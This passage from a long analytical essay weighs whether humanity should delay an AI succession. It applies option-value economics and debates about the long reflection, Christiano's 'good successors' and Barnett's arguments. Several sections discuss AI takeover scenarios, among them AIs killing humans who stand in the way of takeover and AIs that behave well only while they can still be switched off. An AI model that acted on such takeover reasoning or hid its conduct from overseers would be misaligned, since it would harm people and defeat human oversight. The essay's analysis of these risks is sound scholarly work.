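The same arithmetic can also count against coexistence. Humans with a galaxy of their own might build a rival AI or start a war, and a one in 20 billion risk to the AI civilization would be as large an expected loss as giving up the reserve. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, the author addresses this by assuming that the AIs make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world. So the AIs may give up little by coexisting with humans only if humans have no power.

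Coexistence is also a succession that humans couldn't undo. It could save people now living, the species and much of human culture, but humans would give up control of nearly everything outside the reserve. To an impartial consequentialist, that loss doesn't matter if the AIs use the resources well. The forum essay is about humanity's own prospects, and it argues against accepting a "sliver" within 10 years when humanity could get much more by waiting, perhaps for 1,000 years. At Ord's rate, a 1,000-year wait would lose about two parts in 10 million of the universe, while coexistence on Bostrom's terms would give up all but one galaxy. Coexistence is therefore a strong alternative to replacement, but it doesn't remove the reason to wait, since people could also divide the universe after waiting.

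### Whether AIs would respect the reserve

AIs might not grant a reserve even if it took very little of their resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, the AI would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. This is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't send strangers $77 just because he can afford it.

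Yudkowsky's analogy shows that AIs wouldn't have a motive to preserve humanity just because it would take few resources, but they might have other motives. A commenter on the forum essay noted that people spend some of their resources on endangered species and historical relics, and that a similar fraction from AIs would be enough to preserve humanity. The essay's author thinks that training on human text could give AIs a slight concern for human welfare, comparable to most people's reluctance to let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out when they could save it with very few resources. Another commenter called the balance "very fragile", since a little less concern would mean extinction and a little more would mean sharing power. The author's rough guesses are a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the universe.

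An AI's decision whether to spare humans may also depend less on the resources they would use than on the threat they pose. Turchin thinks that an AI early in its development would be most likely to kill humans because they stood in the way of its takeover, not because it wanted their atoms. The resources needed for a reserve in the distant future would be irrelevant to that decision.

People who want a worthy successor might build only AIs with good values, but those AIs would still have Häggström's reason to take the last galaxy if their values were strictly consequentialist. A reserve would be secure only if the AIs around it valued keeping promises, or the humans inside it, enough to forgo that gain. The humans could do little if the AIs changed their minds.

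### Why AIs might keep humans for their own sake

Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) wrote *An appeal to AI superintelligence* as a letter to an AI with no concern for humans, and it includes a version of the argument for waiting. They argue that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers will soon know far more than it does now, and may discover a use for humans. The AI could recreate humans after killing them, but that might take more resources than keeping them alive, and the recreated humans would trust it less. If the AI is determined to kill humans anyway, Miller and colleagues ask it to make sure first that it can bring them back.

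Turchin points out that an AI that spares humanity can still kill everyone later, while one that kills everyone loses every plan that needed humans. He therefore recommends that an AI postpone all irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe. In an update of the 2023 letter, Chakrabarti (2025) asks the AI to wait, perhaps for hundreds of years. He adds that if the AI is not conscious and believes that conscious beings matter more, it should at least wait until humans have had time to create conscious superintelligences.

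This kind of reasoning protects humans only while the AI is uncertain. One reader answered the 2023 letter in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. Such an AI would keep humans while it didn't know whether they were useful, but its top priority would be working out the best strategy, so it wouldn't stay uncertain for long.

The AI could also keep its options open without keeping many people alive. Turchin estimates that housing all of humanity in space stations would take about 100 billion tons of material, less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system. But a small group would need only a base of several thousand tons or less, and information about humans would fit into a few milligrams of advanced storage. An AI that valued humans only for their possible future uses would have reason to use as few resources as its purpose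 allowed, so it might keep only DNA and archives, in which case nearly everyone alive would still die.

The letters also appeal to the AI's caution about other powerful beings. Aliens might be less willing to trust an AI that had killed its creators, or the AI might be inside a simulation designed to test how it treats them. Turchin argues that giving humanity a millionth of its resources would be worthwhile for the AI if doing so improved its chances of survival by more than one in a million. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, a millionth would be the energy of about 100,000 stars, so this argument could favour giving humans a generous reserve as well as letting them survive. But an AI might ignore arguments from small probabilities, or imagine testers who reward the opposite behaviour. Turchin puts the chance that messages like his would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1 percent.

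## How an irreversible choice makes waiting valuable

Turchin advises a future AI to postpone irreversible acts until it knows more, and economics has a more precise counterpart to this advice. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) study decisions that permanently destroy a natural asset, such as building on wild land. If people will later learn more about what the asset is worth, a standard cost-benefit analysis overstates the value of immediate development.

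Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. They added "quasi" because economists had another concept of option value, which depends on people's aversion to risk. Later economists often dropped the prefix. Quasi-option value exists even for someone who cares only about expected value, so a consequentialist can accept it without being risk-averse.

### Two periods and one permanent choice

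*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out the simplest version. The owner of a tract of land can preserve or develop it in each of two periods, but development is permanent. The owner learns the benefits of the second period only when it begins.

Let B₁(0) be the first-period benefit of preserving the land and B₁(1) the benefit of developing it. Let B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) be the same for the second period, where θ stands for whatever the owner has yet to learn, and let E mean the average over the possibilities. Developing now is worth

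V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

and preserving now is worth

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

The "max" appears because an owner who has preserved the land can look at the facts in the second period and pick whichever use is better. An owner who has developed it can't. An analyst who overlooks this chance to learn will compare averages instead, and put the value of preserving at

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

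The difference between the two is the quasi-option value:

V(0) − V*(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

It is the average result of choosing after learning, minus the average result of the single choice that is best on average. It can't be negative, because choosing separately in each case does at least as well as making one choice for all cases. Fisher concedes that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have done it.

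According to Fisher, Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) interprets this quantity as a conditional value of information. The information is valuable only if nobody has developed the land in the first period.

The economist Freeman objected in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preserving, V(0) − V(1), which can be negative. If the immediate benefits of development are large enough, going ahead is right, even though development is irreversible and more information is coming. They agreed with Freeman that quasi-option value is not a separate kind of benefit. V(0) already includes it, so adding it would count it twice.

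### When to build a factory

Dixit and Pindyck studied the same problem for firms in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic model, as Fisher presents it, a firm can pay a fixed sum for a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Next year the price of widgets will rise or fall, then stay at its new level.

Suppose the factory costs $1,000, a widget sells for $100 today, the later price will be $150 or $50 with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the firm builds now, its expected revenue is worth $1,100. That leaves a profit of $100, so the firm should build under the usual rule. But if it waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen, in which case the profit is $650. A one-in-two chance of $650 a year from now is worth about $295 today. The firm therefore gains about $195 by waiting, even though building now would be profitable.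 Dixit and Pindyck conclude that a firm should count the value of the option it gives up as part of the cost of investing.

Fisher argues that this gain and quasi-option value are formally the same. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Traeger showing that they are related but distinct. The factory illustrates the difference. If the firm waited a year and then built regardless of the price, it would make its $100 a year late, which is worth $91 today. Learning the price before deciding raises this to $295, so the quasi-option value is about $204. That figure leaves out the $9 lost by waiting, and subtracting it gives the investor's gain of $195. For an AI succession the distinction hardly matters to a consequentialist, because a century's delay loses so little value on a cosmic scale.

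### The calculation for a succession

Suppose that a human future is worth 0.4, and that an AI civilization is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. It might be worth 1 if its members lived rich conscious lives, and 0 if they experienced nothing. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Replacing humanity now is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Ruling out a succession forever is worth 0.4. If these were the only two choices, a consequentialist would replace humanity.

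Now suppose people can wait a century, find out for certain what an AI civilization would be worth, and then choose. If the answer is 1, they go ahead. If it is 0, they keep the human future. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

That is 0.2 more than replacing humanity now. All of the gain comes from the bad half of cases, in which humanity keeps a future worth 0.4 instead of ending up with nothing. At Ord's rate, a century of delay loses about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ of the attainable value, so the gain is over ten million times the loss. Waiting a billion years would put about 20 percent of the affectable universe out of reach, but it would still be worth about 0.56.

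Waiting also beats a permanent ban, by 0.3. The OECD chapter reaches the same result for a forest. Waiting is better than committing to preserve the forest forever, as long as conversion might turn out to be the better use. Option value is therefore a reason not to rule out a succession permanently, as well as a reason not to carry one out now.

Nobody is likely to get perfect information, though. Suppose instead that the evidence is right 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. Half the time it will be favourable. The probability that an AI civilization would be worth 1 then rises to 70 percent, and replacing humanity is worth 0.7. The other half of the time the probability falls to 30 percent, so people keep the human future and get 0.4. Waiting is now worth

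0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55,

and the gain has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.05.

If the evidence is right only 60 percent of the time, the gain from waiting disappears. Bad news then lowers the value of replacement to 0.4, which is no worse than the human future. With even weaker evidence, replacement looks better than the human future whatever the evidence shows. People would make the same choice after waiting as before, so they would lose a little by delaying and gain nothing.

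When the evidence is more than 60 percent accurate, the gain is half the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 0.6. This outweighs the loss from a century of delay once accuracy is about two millionths of a percentage point above the threshold. Whether to wait here therefore depends almost entirely on whether the evidence could be good enough to change the decision, and very little on the size of the loss from delay.

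How good it has to be depends on how confident people are to begin with. The last column of this table is for someone who is already 90 percent sure that an AI civilization would be worth 1.

| How often the evidence is right | Value of waiting if 50% sure (replacing now: 0.5) | Value of waiting if 90% sure (replacing now: 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
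| 90% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.675 | 0.911 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The confident person gains nothing from waiting unless the evidence is right more than 93 percent of the time. An enthusiast for succession who is this confident could accept the arithmetic and still see no reason to wait. Anyone trying to persuade them would first have to show that their confidence is misplaced.

The value of the human future also matters. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.4, perfect information adds only 0.05, and the evidence must be right more than 90 percent of the time to add anything. The OECD chapter describes a similar result from one of the few attempts to measure quasi-option value, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other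 countries.

### What the gain depends on

Waiting is valuable in this example only because people are uncertain and could learn something that changes their choice. Its value also depends on two conditions that are easier to miss.

One is that the option to carry out a succession has to survive the wait. Suppose that a permanent ban might remove it, and that humanity then gets 0.4 whatever it has learned. With perfect information, waiting still beats replacing now if the option has more than a one-in-three chance of surviving. With evidence that is right 70 percent of the time, the chance has to be more than two in three. (A catastrophe would be worse than a ban, since it would destroy the human future as well.)

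*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, cites the business strategy researchers Adner and Levinthal, who argue that a decision made in stages is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the losses in the meantime, and a genuine decision left to make. A promise to reconsider succession in a hundred years would fail this test if nobody then had the authority to decide.

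The other condition is that replacement must be harder to reverse than waiting. If people could try out an AI civilization, learn the same facts from it and then restore the human future without losing anything, replacing now would also be worth 0.7, and waiting would have no advantage. Waiting gains 0.2 in the example because people can still choose replacement later but can't undo it.

This is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions about option value need modifying when people can choose any level of development between none and full. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the prospect of learning still favours the more flexible choice if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but not if people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. An impartial consequentialist has no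 such reluctance, though someone who insisted that each generation should do about equally well might.

### Adopting a technology that may prove harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model how a new technology spreads through an economy, which is very different from a succession, but the problem has a similar structure.

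In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses. If that disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn this at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. They also assume a risk-neutral planner who discounts the future at a higher rate than the new technology grows.

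A sector should then adopt the new technology once

yearly gain from using it > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, η is the probability that the sector gets stuck, and L is the discounted loss from being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain from switching grows, so every sector eventually adopts, starting with the least dangerous. The best path usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

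In their numerical illustration, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. A sector has a 50 percent chance of getting stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output. The probability of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. At 3.8 percent, the best path takes almost 60.

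A better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, its damage grows along with its capabilities. Second, faster growth puts more of the total value in the distant future, so a short delay now loses a smaller share of it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls towards zero. A consequentialist who says that the universe is too big for a century's delay to matter is using the second reason.

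The result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The timings are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress how uncertain all the parameters are.

The model suggests that an argument for waiting need not recommend waiting forever, because each year without a disaster brings adoption closer. But those years are reassuring only if a disaster would become visible during the wait. If AI systems had no experiences, no accident would reveal it, and people would learn very little from a century without news unless somebody had been investigating.

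Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on this by taxing use of the technology, or by keeping it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen far enough. Sector restrictions could delay a handover of political control to AI while letting AI spread through most of the economy.

### Information that comes only from acting

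Sometimes the only way to learn whether something is a good idea is to do it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. In such cases, they agree with Freeman that the prospect of learning is a reason for some development now. But they think such cases are less common than they seem. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. Even where learning does require development, the prospect of learning only justifies as much development as the learning requires, so if a few wells are enough to settle the question, it is not a reason to drill the whole coast.

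Gans (2024) makes this objection to Acemoglu and Lensman in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls the learning they assume "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which the chance of detecting a harm is proportional to how widely people use AI.

For example, suppose in his two-period model that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 35 percent chance that it also does damage of 3 in each period. The second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. The expected return in a single period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so without learning, nobody should adopt it. If adoption is reversible, though, people can adopt AI everywhere, learn for certain whether it is harmful, and drop it if it is. They lose 0.05 on average in the first period and gain 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 in the second, so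 adoption is clearly worthwhile.

If adoption is irreversible, people learn just as much by adopting everywhere, but they can't use what they learn. They lose 0.05 in the first period and the equivalent of another 0.045 in the second. They do best by adopting at about 46 percent of full scale, for an expected gain of about 0.09. This gives them a 46 percent chance of detecting the harm if it exists, while limiting how much they adopt permanently. So learning by doing can favour some early adoption even when it is permanent and people are pessimistic about it, though it makes optimists more cautious.

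Replacing humanity corresponds to irreversible adoption everywhere. It might reveal exactly what an AI civilization is worth, but no humans would be left to act on the answer. If people can learn about AI civilizations only by creating them, they have a reason to run trials small enough to end, and possibly to start them soon. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* reaches a similar conclusion for firms. A firm that runs a pilot learns how AI would work in its own organization at limited cost and can still decide against full deployment, while one that merely waits keeps its flexibility but learns nothing about this.

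In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that it can never scale back. It learns more as the scale increases and as time passes, and some side effects may appear only after enough time at a large enough scale. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns, or how far its interests diverge from society's.

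Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's growth in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommended a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experimentation. For a succession, a speed limit would cap how much control AI systems could gain in any year. It would work only if regulators noticed the warning signs before the cap reached the point where humans could no longer take control back.

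### When waiting is irreversible too

The two-period model assumes that preserving the land permanently loses only one period's benefits, which isn't true of climate policy. The OECD chapter identifies two irreversibilities. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which favours waiting for better science, but warming during the wait may also be irreversible, which favours acting now. An exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and tipping points are near.

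Waiting before a succession also means permanently losing some galaxies and lives, and humanity could lose the opportunity altogether. A consequentialist who believed that humanity had to choose today or never would face only the original choice between 0.5 and 0.4, and would choose replacement.

Rivals can also take away the option to build later, which a firm with no competitors keeps while it waits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Taking longer makes deployment safer, and deploying with no safety testing almost guarantees a misaligned system. But each state decides when to deploy by comparing what it would get as the leader with what it would get as the follower.

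Waiting also achieves little if nobody uses the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes this point about safety research at an AI company that has to keep risk below a ceiling without falling too far behind a rival. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model to about a fifty-seventh of what it would otherwise be. This takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months to finish development, 12 more than it would need at full speed. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can satisfy both limits.

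Gan also finds that a company can make up for some of the delay. In the scenario, a company's computing power quadruples every year, so one that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under one such plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. These figures rest on forecasters' judgments, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

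## What waiting could teach, and who would act on it

To decide well about an AI succession, people would have to learn about both AI minds and morality. Time helps more with some of these questions than with others, and whoever was in charge after the wait would have to act on the answers.

### What people would need to find out

People would need to know whether AIs are conscious. According to functionalist theories, consciousness depends on what a system computes, whatever it is made of, so a suitably designed AI would be conscious. Decades of brain research could make these theories more or less plausible. The AIs' own testimony would help less, because an AI trained on human writing could describe an inner life without having one.

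People can more easily study what AIs value, by giving them limited responsibilities and watching what they do. But an AI that behaves well while humans can still switch it off may behave differently once they can't, so even a long record of good behaviour would leave some doubt about what AIs would do after a succession.

No experiment can show whether replacing humanity would be permissible, so people could make progress on that question only by argument. They might discover that they have duties to AIs. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. If so, keeping such AIs under human control for a century of study could be a serious wrong. That is a reason to settle as many questions as possible before building them,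 though some may be unanswerable until they exist.

People would also need to know what kind of future they would want after long and careful thought. Several philosophers have proposed setting aside a period of history for this reflection.

### The long reflection

*What is existential security* quotes the passage in *The Precipice* (2020) where Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential.

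The aim of the long reflection, in the passages quoted by *Reading List Preview* (2022), is to reach a final answer about which future would be best. If moral questions have no true answers, Ord would settle for whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they wouldn't converge, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, perhaps by dividing the galaxies among them. He guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on this before making major irreversible changes.

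Ord told the interviewer Fitch that he imagines a public conversation that people could join while others got on with their own projects. Participants might discuss how far humans should alter their bodies, or whether many separate civilizations would need a constitution to stop them fighting. He thinks humans matter so much because they are the only beings on Earth who can respond to moral arguments, which makes them stewards of value, but he doesn't think all value lies in the human species. This stewardship would be a weaker reason for keeping humans in charge if AIs could also respond to moral arguments.

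The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes at length. Humanity, safe from calamity, would spend many centuries debating what a flourishing society is before spreading to the stars. MacAskill wants many different cultures to exist side by side, with fairly free migration between them, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better. No culture should become powerful enough to conquer the rest, and rules against lying and brainwashing should be especially strict for people in power. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he adds that there would be less pressure to race today if everyone could be sure that nobody would lock in their values.

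Hanson (2021), who rejects the whole scheme in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, says that proposals for the length of the reflection range from centuries to millions of years. At Ord's rate of loss from cosmic expansion, even a million years would put only about 0.02 percent of the affectable universe out of reach. Waiting could also be worthwhile without producing a final answer, as long as it produced evidence good enough to change the decision about succession.

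*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* worries that people would reason worse during a long reflection. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because doubting them carries a stigma. And if the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at each other's expense, so they would use moral arguments to compete for wealth. The post admits that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out growth. This is a serious objection to a reflection that stops economic growth, but people can postpone an AI succession without doing that.

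The EA Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* reports another criticism, that the phases can't be kept apart. To eliminate nearly all existential risk, humanity would probably have to make large irreversible decisions about global governance, space and cognitive enhancement, which are the decisions it was supposed to reflect on first. A decision to wait could have the same problem. If only a permanent world authority could reliably prevent a succession, setting one up would already settle much of the future.

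It is also unclear who would do the reflecting. Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He adds that wanting a plurality of values is different from tolerating people who are closed-minded or morally cautious. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that participants would come to see dissent as a failure to reflect, and so lose sympathy with everyone who disagreed. Many people would presumably refuse replacement on grounds of conscience, whatever they heard about the AIs' merits. If those running the process treated that refusal as a mistake to correct, they would be assuming part of the answer in advance.

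### Which AIs would make good successors

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has written an influential essay on when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. An aligned AI, in his sense, tries to do what the people it works for want. He calls an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth at least 0.9.

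Christiano distinguishes between an AI that might be able to suffer, so that people ought to treat it well, and one that might have preferences that are good to satisfy. The two properties are easy to confuse, but the preferences matter more for the long-run future. He argues that it's just as realistic to compare AIs to corporations as to humanity's children. People who think of them as children tend to assume they would fill the universe with some strange equivalent of art, but one can equally imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading across the galaxies and maximizing some equivalent of profit. He also warns that companies will be able to build AIs optimized to seem sympathetic, and that anyone who doubted those AIs would then look like a moral monster.

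Christiano thinks at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he uses a deliberately extreme example to show that an AI could deserve control without having been designed to obey anyone. Suppose people simulated the evolution of life until it produced a civilization, and then tested whether that civilization was "nice", meaning that it would hand its own world to a simulated civilization rather than risk extinction. If it passed, they would give it control of the real world. If every civilization did this, the nice ones would in effect swap worlds, which seems better than each running a 10 percent risk of extinction. Christiano calls the plan insane and hideously intractable.

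He guesses that the flourishing of unaligned AIs would recover about 25 percent of the value lost by failing to align them, but says that more thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90 percent. Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would leave people free to decide later. He still wants research on successors now as a fallback, because if alignment proves too difficult, people will have to judge which unaligned AIs are acceptable without first having had their long reflection.

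### Barnett's challenge

Matthew Barnett rejects the usual case for delaying AI on cosmic grounds. He reconstructs it from three premises: a small cut in existential risk is worth far more than a slightly earlier start, as Bostrom claims; AI could drive humans extinct or disempower them; and delay gives researchers time to make this less likely. The conclusion is that the benefits of delay outweigh its drawbacks.

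Barnett objects that the argument treats an AI takeover like an asteroid impact. An asteroid could end civilization and everything it might have become, but after an AI takeover a civilization would still exist. AIs could spread through the galaxies and create enormous value there, so the takeover wouldn't waste the cosmos in Bostrom's sense. It would be more like one generation dying and another taking its place, as already happens over a century. Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, and he thinks their interests may favour faster AI, since it could bring medical advances. But a utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, so it makes no difference in itself whether the people of the future are humans or AIs.

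He accepts that a utilitarian could have other reasons for delay: AIs might not be conscious, might create vast suffering, or might care less than humans do about producing welfare. But he says that effective altruists rarely offer evidence for these claims, and that many of them hold functionalist theories that imply AIs probably would be conscious. Even if AIs are less certain than humans to be conscious, he argues, they might also be more conscious, and most humans aren't utilitarians either. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that many people are just picturing a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He concludes that, without better evidence, the preference for a human future is speciesist, meaning that it favours a group merely for its species.

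One commenter replied that an AI civilization would be worse "by our lights" because AIs wouldn't share our values. Barnett asked whose values, given how much humans disagree, and suggested rereading such arguments with "North American values" in place of "human values". This is a good reply to someone who claims to be impartial, but a weaker one to someone who openly cares about humanity's survival for its own sake, as another commenter did, or who thinks a takeover would violate people's rights.

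He is right that Bostrom's exchange rate, a delay of over 10 million years for one percentage point of existential risk, doesn't carry over unchanged. Suppose an AI takeover leaves a civilization worth a fraction v of the human one. Then

delay worth one percentage point of takeover risk = 10,000,000 × (1 − v) years.

If v is 0.25, as Christiano guesses, one percentage point is worth a delay of 7.5 million years. If v is 0.9, it is worth a million years, and if v is 0.999, it is worth 10,000. A century's delay would not be worth one percentage point only if the AI civilization were better than the human one, or worse by less than a thousandth of a percent. Knowing little about AI civilizations is not by itself a reason to expect such a close match.

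Barnett's response is that the uncertainty is symmetric. An AI civilization could be far more valuable than a human one or far less, so we should suspend judgment. Suppose he is right. Let a human future be worth 1, and let an AI future be worth 1 + s or 1 − s with equal probability. The average is 1 either way, so a consequentialist who has to choose today has no reason to prefer humans. But if people can wait for evidence that is right with probability p, and hand over only when it favours the AIs,

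gain from waiting = (p − 0.5) × s.

With s = 1 and evidence that is right 60 percent of the time, the gain is 0.1. Even evidence that is right 51 percent of the time gives a gain of 0.01, over 500,000 times the loss from a century's delay at Ord's rate. Such weak evidence can change the choice because the two options start out equally good. In the previous section's example, replacement started out ahead, so the evidence had to be at least 60 percent accurate. The less Barnett claims to know about AI civilizations, therefore, the stronger his reason to learn more before an irreversible replacement, as long as the loss from delay is tiny and nothing else goes wrong during the wait.

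"Far more or far less" is ambiguous, though, if it refers to multiples. Suppose an AI civilization is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as a human one or a tenth as much. If the unit is the value of the human civilization, the AI one is worth 5.05 on average, so replacement looks much better, and waiting helps only if the evidence is right more than about 91 percent of the time. If the unit is the value of the AI civilization, the human one is worth 5.05 on average, so keeping humans looks better under the same beliefs. People would need a fixed unit, such as the happiness produced per galaxy, before they could say whether their uncertainty was symmetric.

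Barnett also denies that delay is neutral. He thinks the present generation will be replaced whatever it does, either by its grandchildren or by AIs, and that delay keeps good options open only if human values are especially likely to lead to good choices. His comparison overlooks that grandchildren could still decide to hand over to AIs, whereas humans could decide nothing once extinct, though having that choice is worth little if the grandchildren would make it badly.

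### Futures in which nobody would use the option

The most serious version of this worry comes from a debate about human extinction. Some people doubt that the future will be good overall, mainly because of risks of suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks). One reply is that we should prevent extinction anyway, because our descendants will know more and can end civilization or stay on Earth if that turns out to be best.

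*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several objections to this reply. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AIs, which would make worse decisions about settling space than we would now. People altruistic enough to stay on Earth for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well anyway, so the option is worth least to the people who would use it.

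Lukas Gloor adds that things are more likely to go wrong by accident than by design, when events pass a point of no return and compassionate people lose control. If careful altruists were running the world and willing to change course, most bad futures would already have been averted. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that settlers who left before humanity finished reflecting would soon be too far apart to coordinate.

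For succession, the option is to hand over control, so it fails when bad rulers keep control. A worldwide dictatorship might be the human future most worth replacing with wise AIs, but its dictator would be especially unlikely to agree. To see how much this could matter, consider the previous section's example, in which a human future was worth 0.4 on average, an AI civilization was equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and replacing humanity immediately was therefore worth 0.5 on average. Suppose now that people are equally likely to be governed carefully or carelessly, and that a human future is worth 0.7 if governed carefully and 0.1 if not. Careful rulers find out what an AI civilization would be worth and act on what they learn, while careless rulers never hand over control.

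| | Keep the human future | Choose after learning | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rulers | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Careless rulers | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.475 |

The option would be worth 0.45 under careless rulers, who don't use it, but only 0.15 under careful rulers, who do. Waiting is therefore slightly worse than replacing humanity at once. If the quality of the human future were unrelated to who used the option, waiting would be worth 0.55 and would still be better.

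This doesn't make immediate replacement wise, because careless people might also carry that out. The example assumes that an AI civilization built today would have an even chance of being good no matter who built it. That seems optimistic if the people in charge now are careless, since they might hand over to something no better than themselves. The comparison also differs from the one in the extinction debate, because extinction would leave no human civilization to cause suffering, whereas replacement would create a powerful civilization that could cause a great deal. A bad succession could produce misaligned AIs, which are one of the dangers Brauner and Grosse-Holz have in mind.

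Gloor still gives option value some weight, because even after a long reflection there would be some harm left to prevent, and our descendants might discover considerations that change how we think about suffering. He concludes that option value makes extinction risk considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so for someone who gives little credence to views that emphasise the good the future could contain. For a succession, the objection mainly changes how people should use the waiting period. Research on AI minds would do little good without work on keeping power dispersed and accountable, so that someone could act on the results.

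Even well-governed people might choose something we find appalling. A commenter on the same post argues that option value works best when "I specifically am the one whose options are being kept open". Humans in control of the future might accept enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous benefits, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter writes that nobody would be reassured if paperclip maximizers paused for a long reflection on what colour the paperclips should be.

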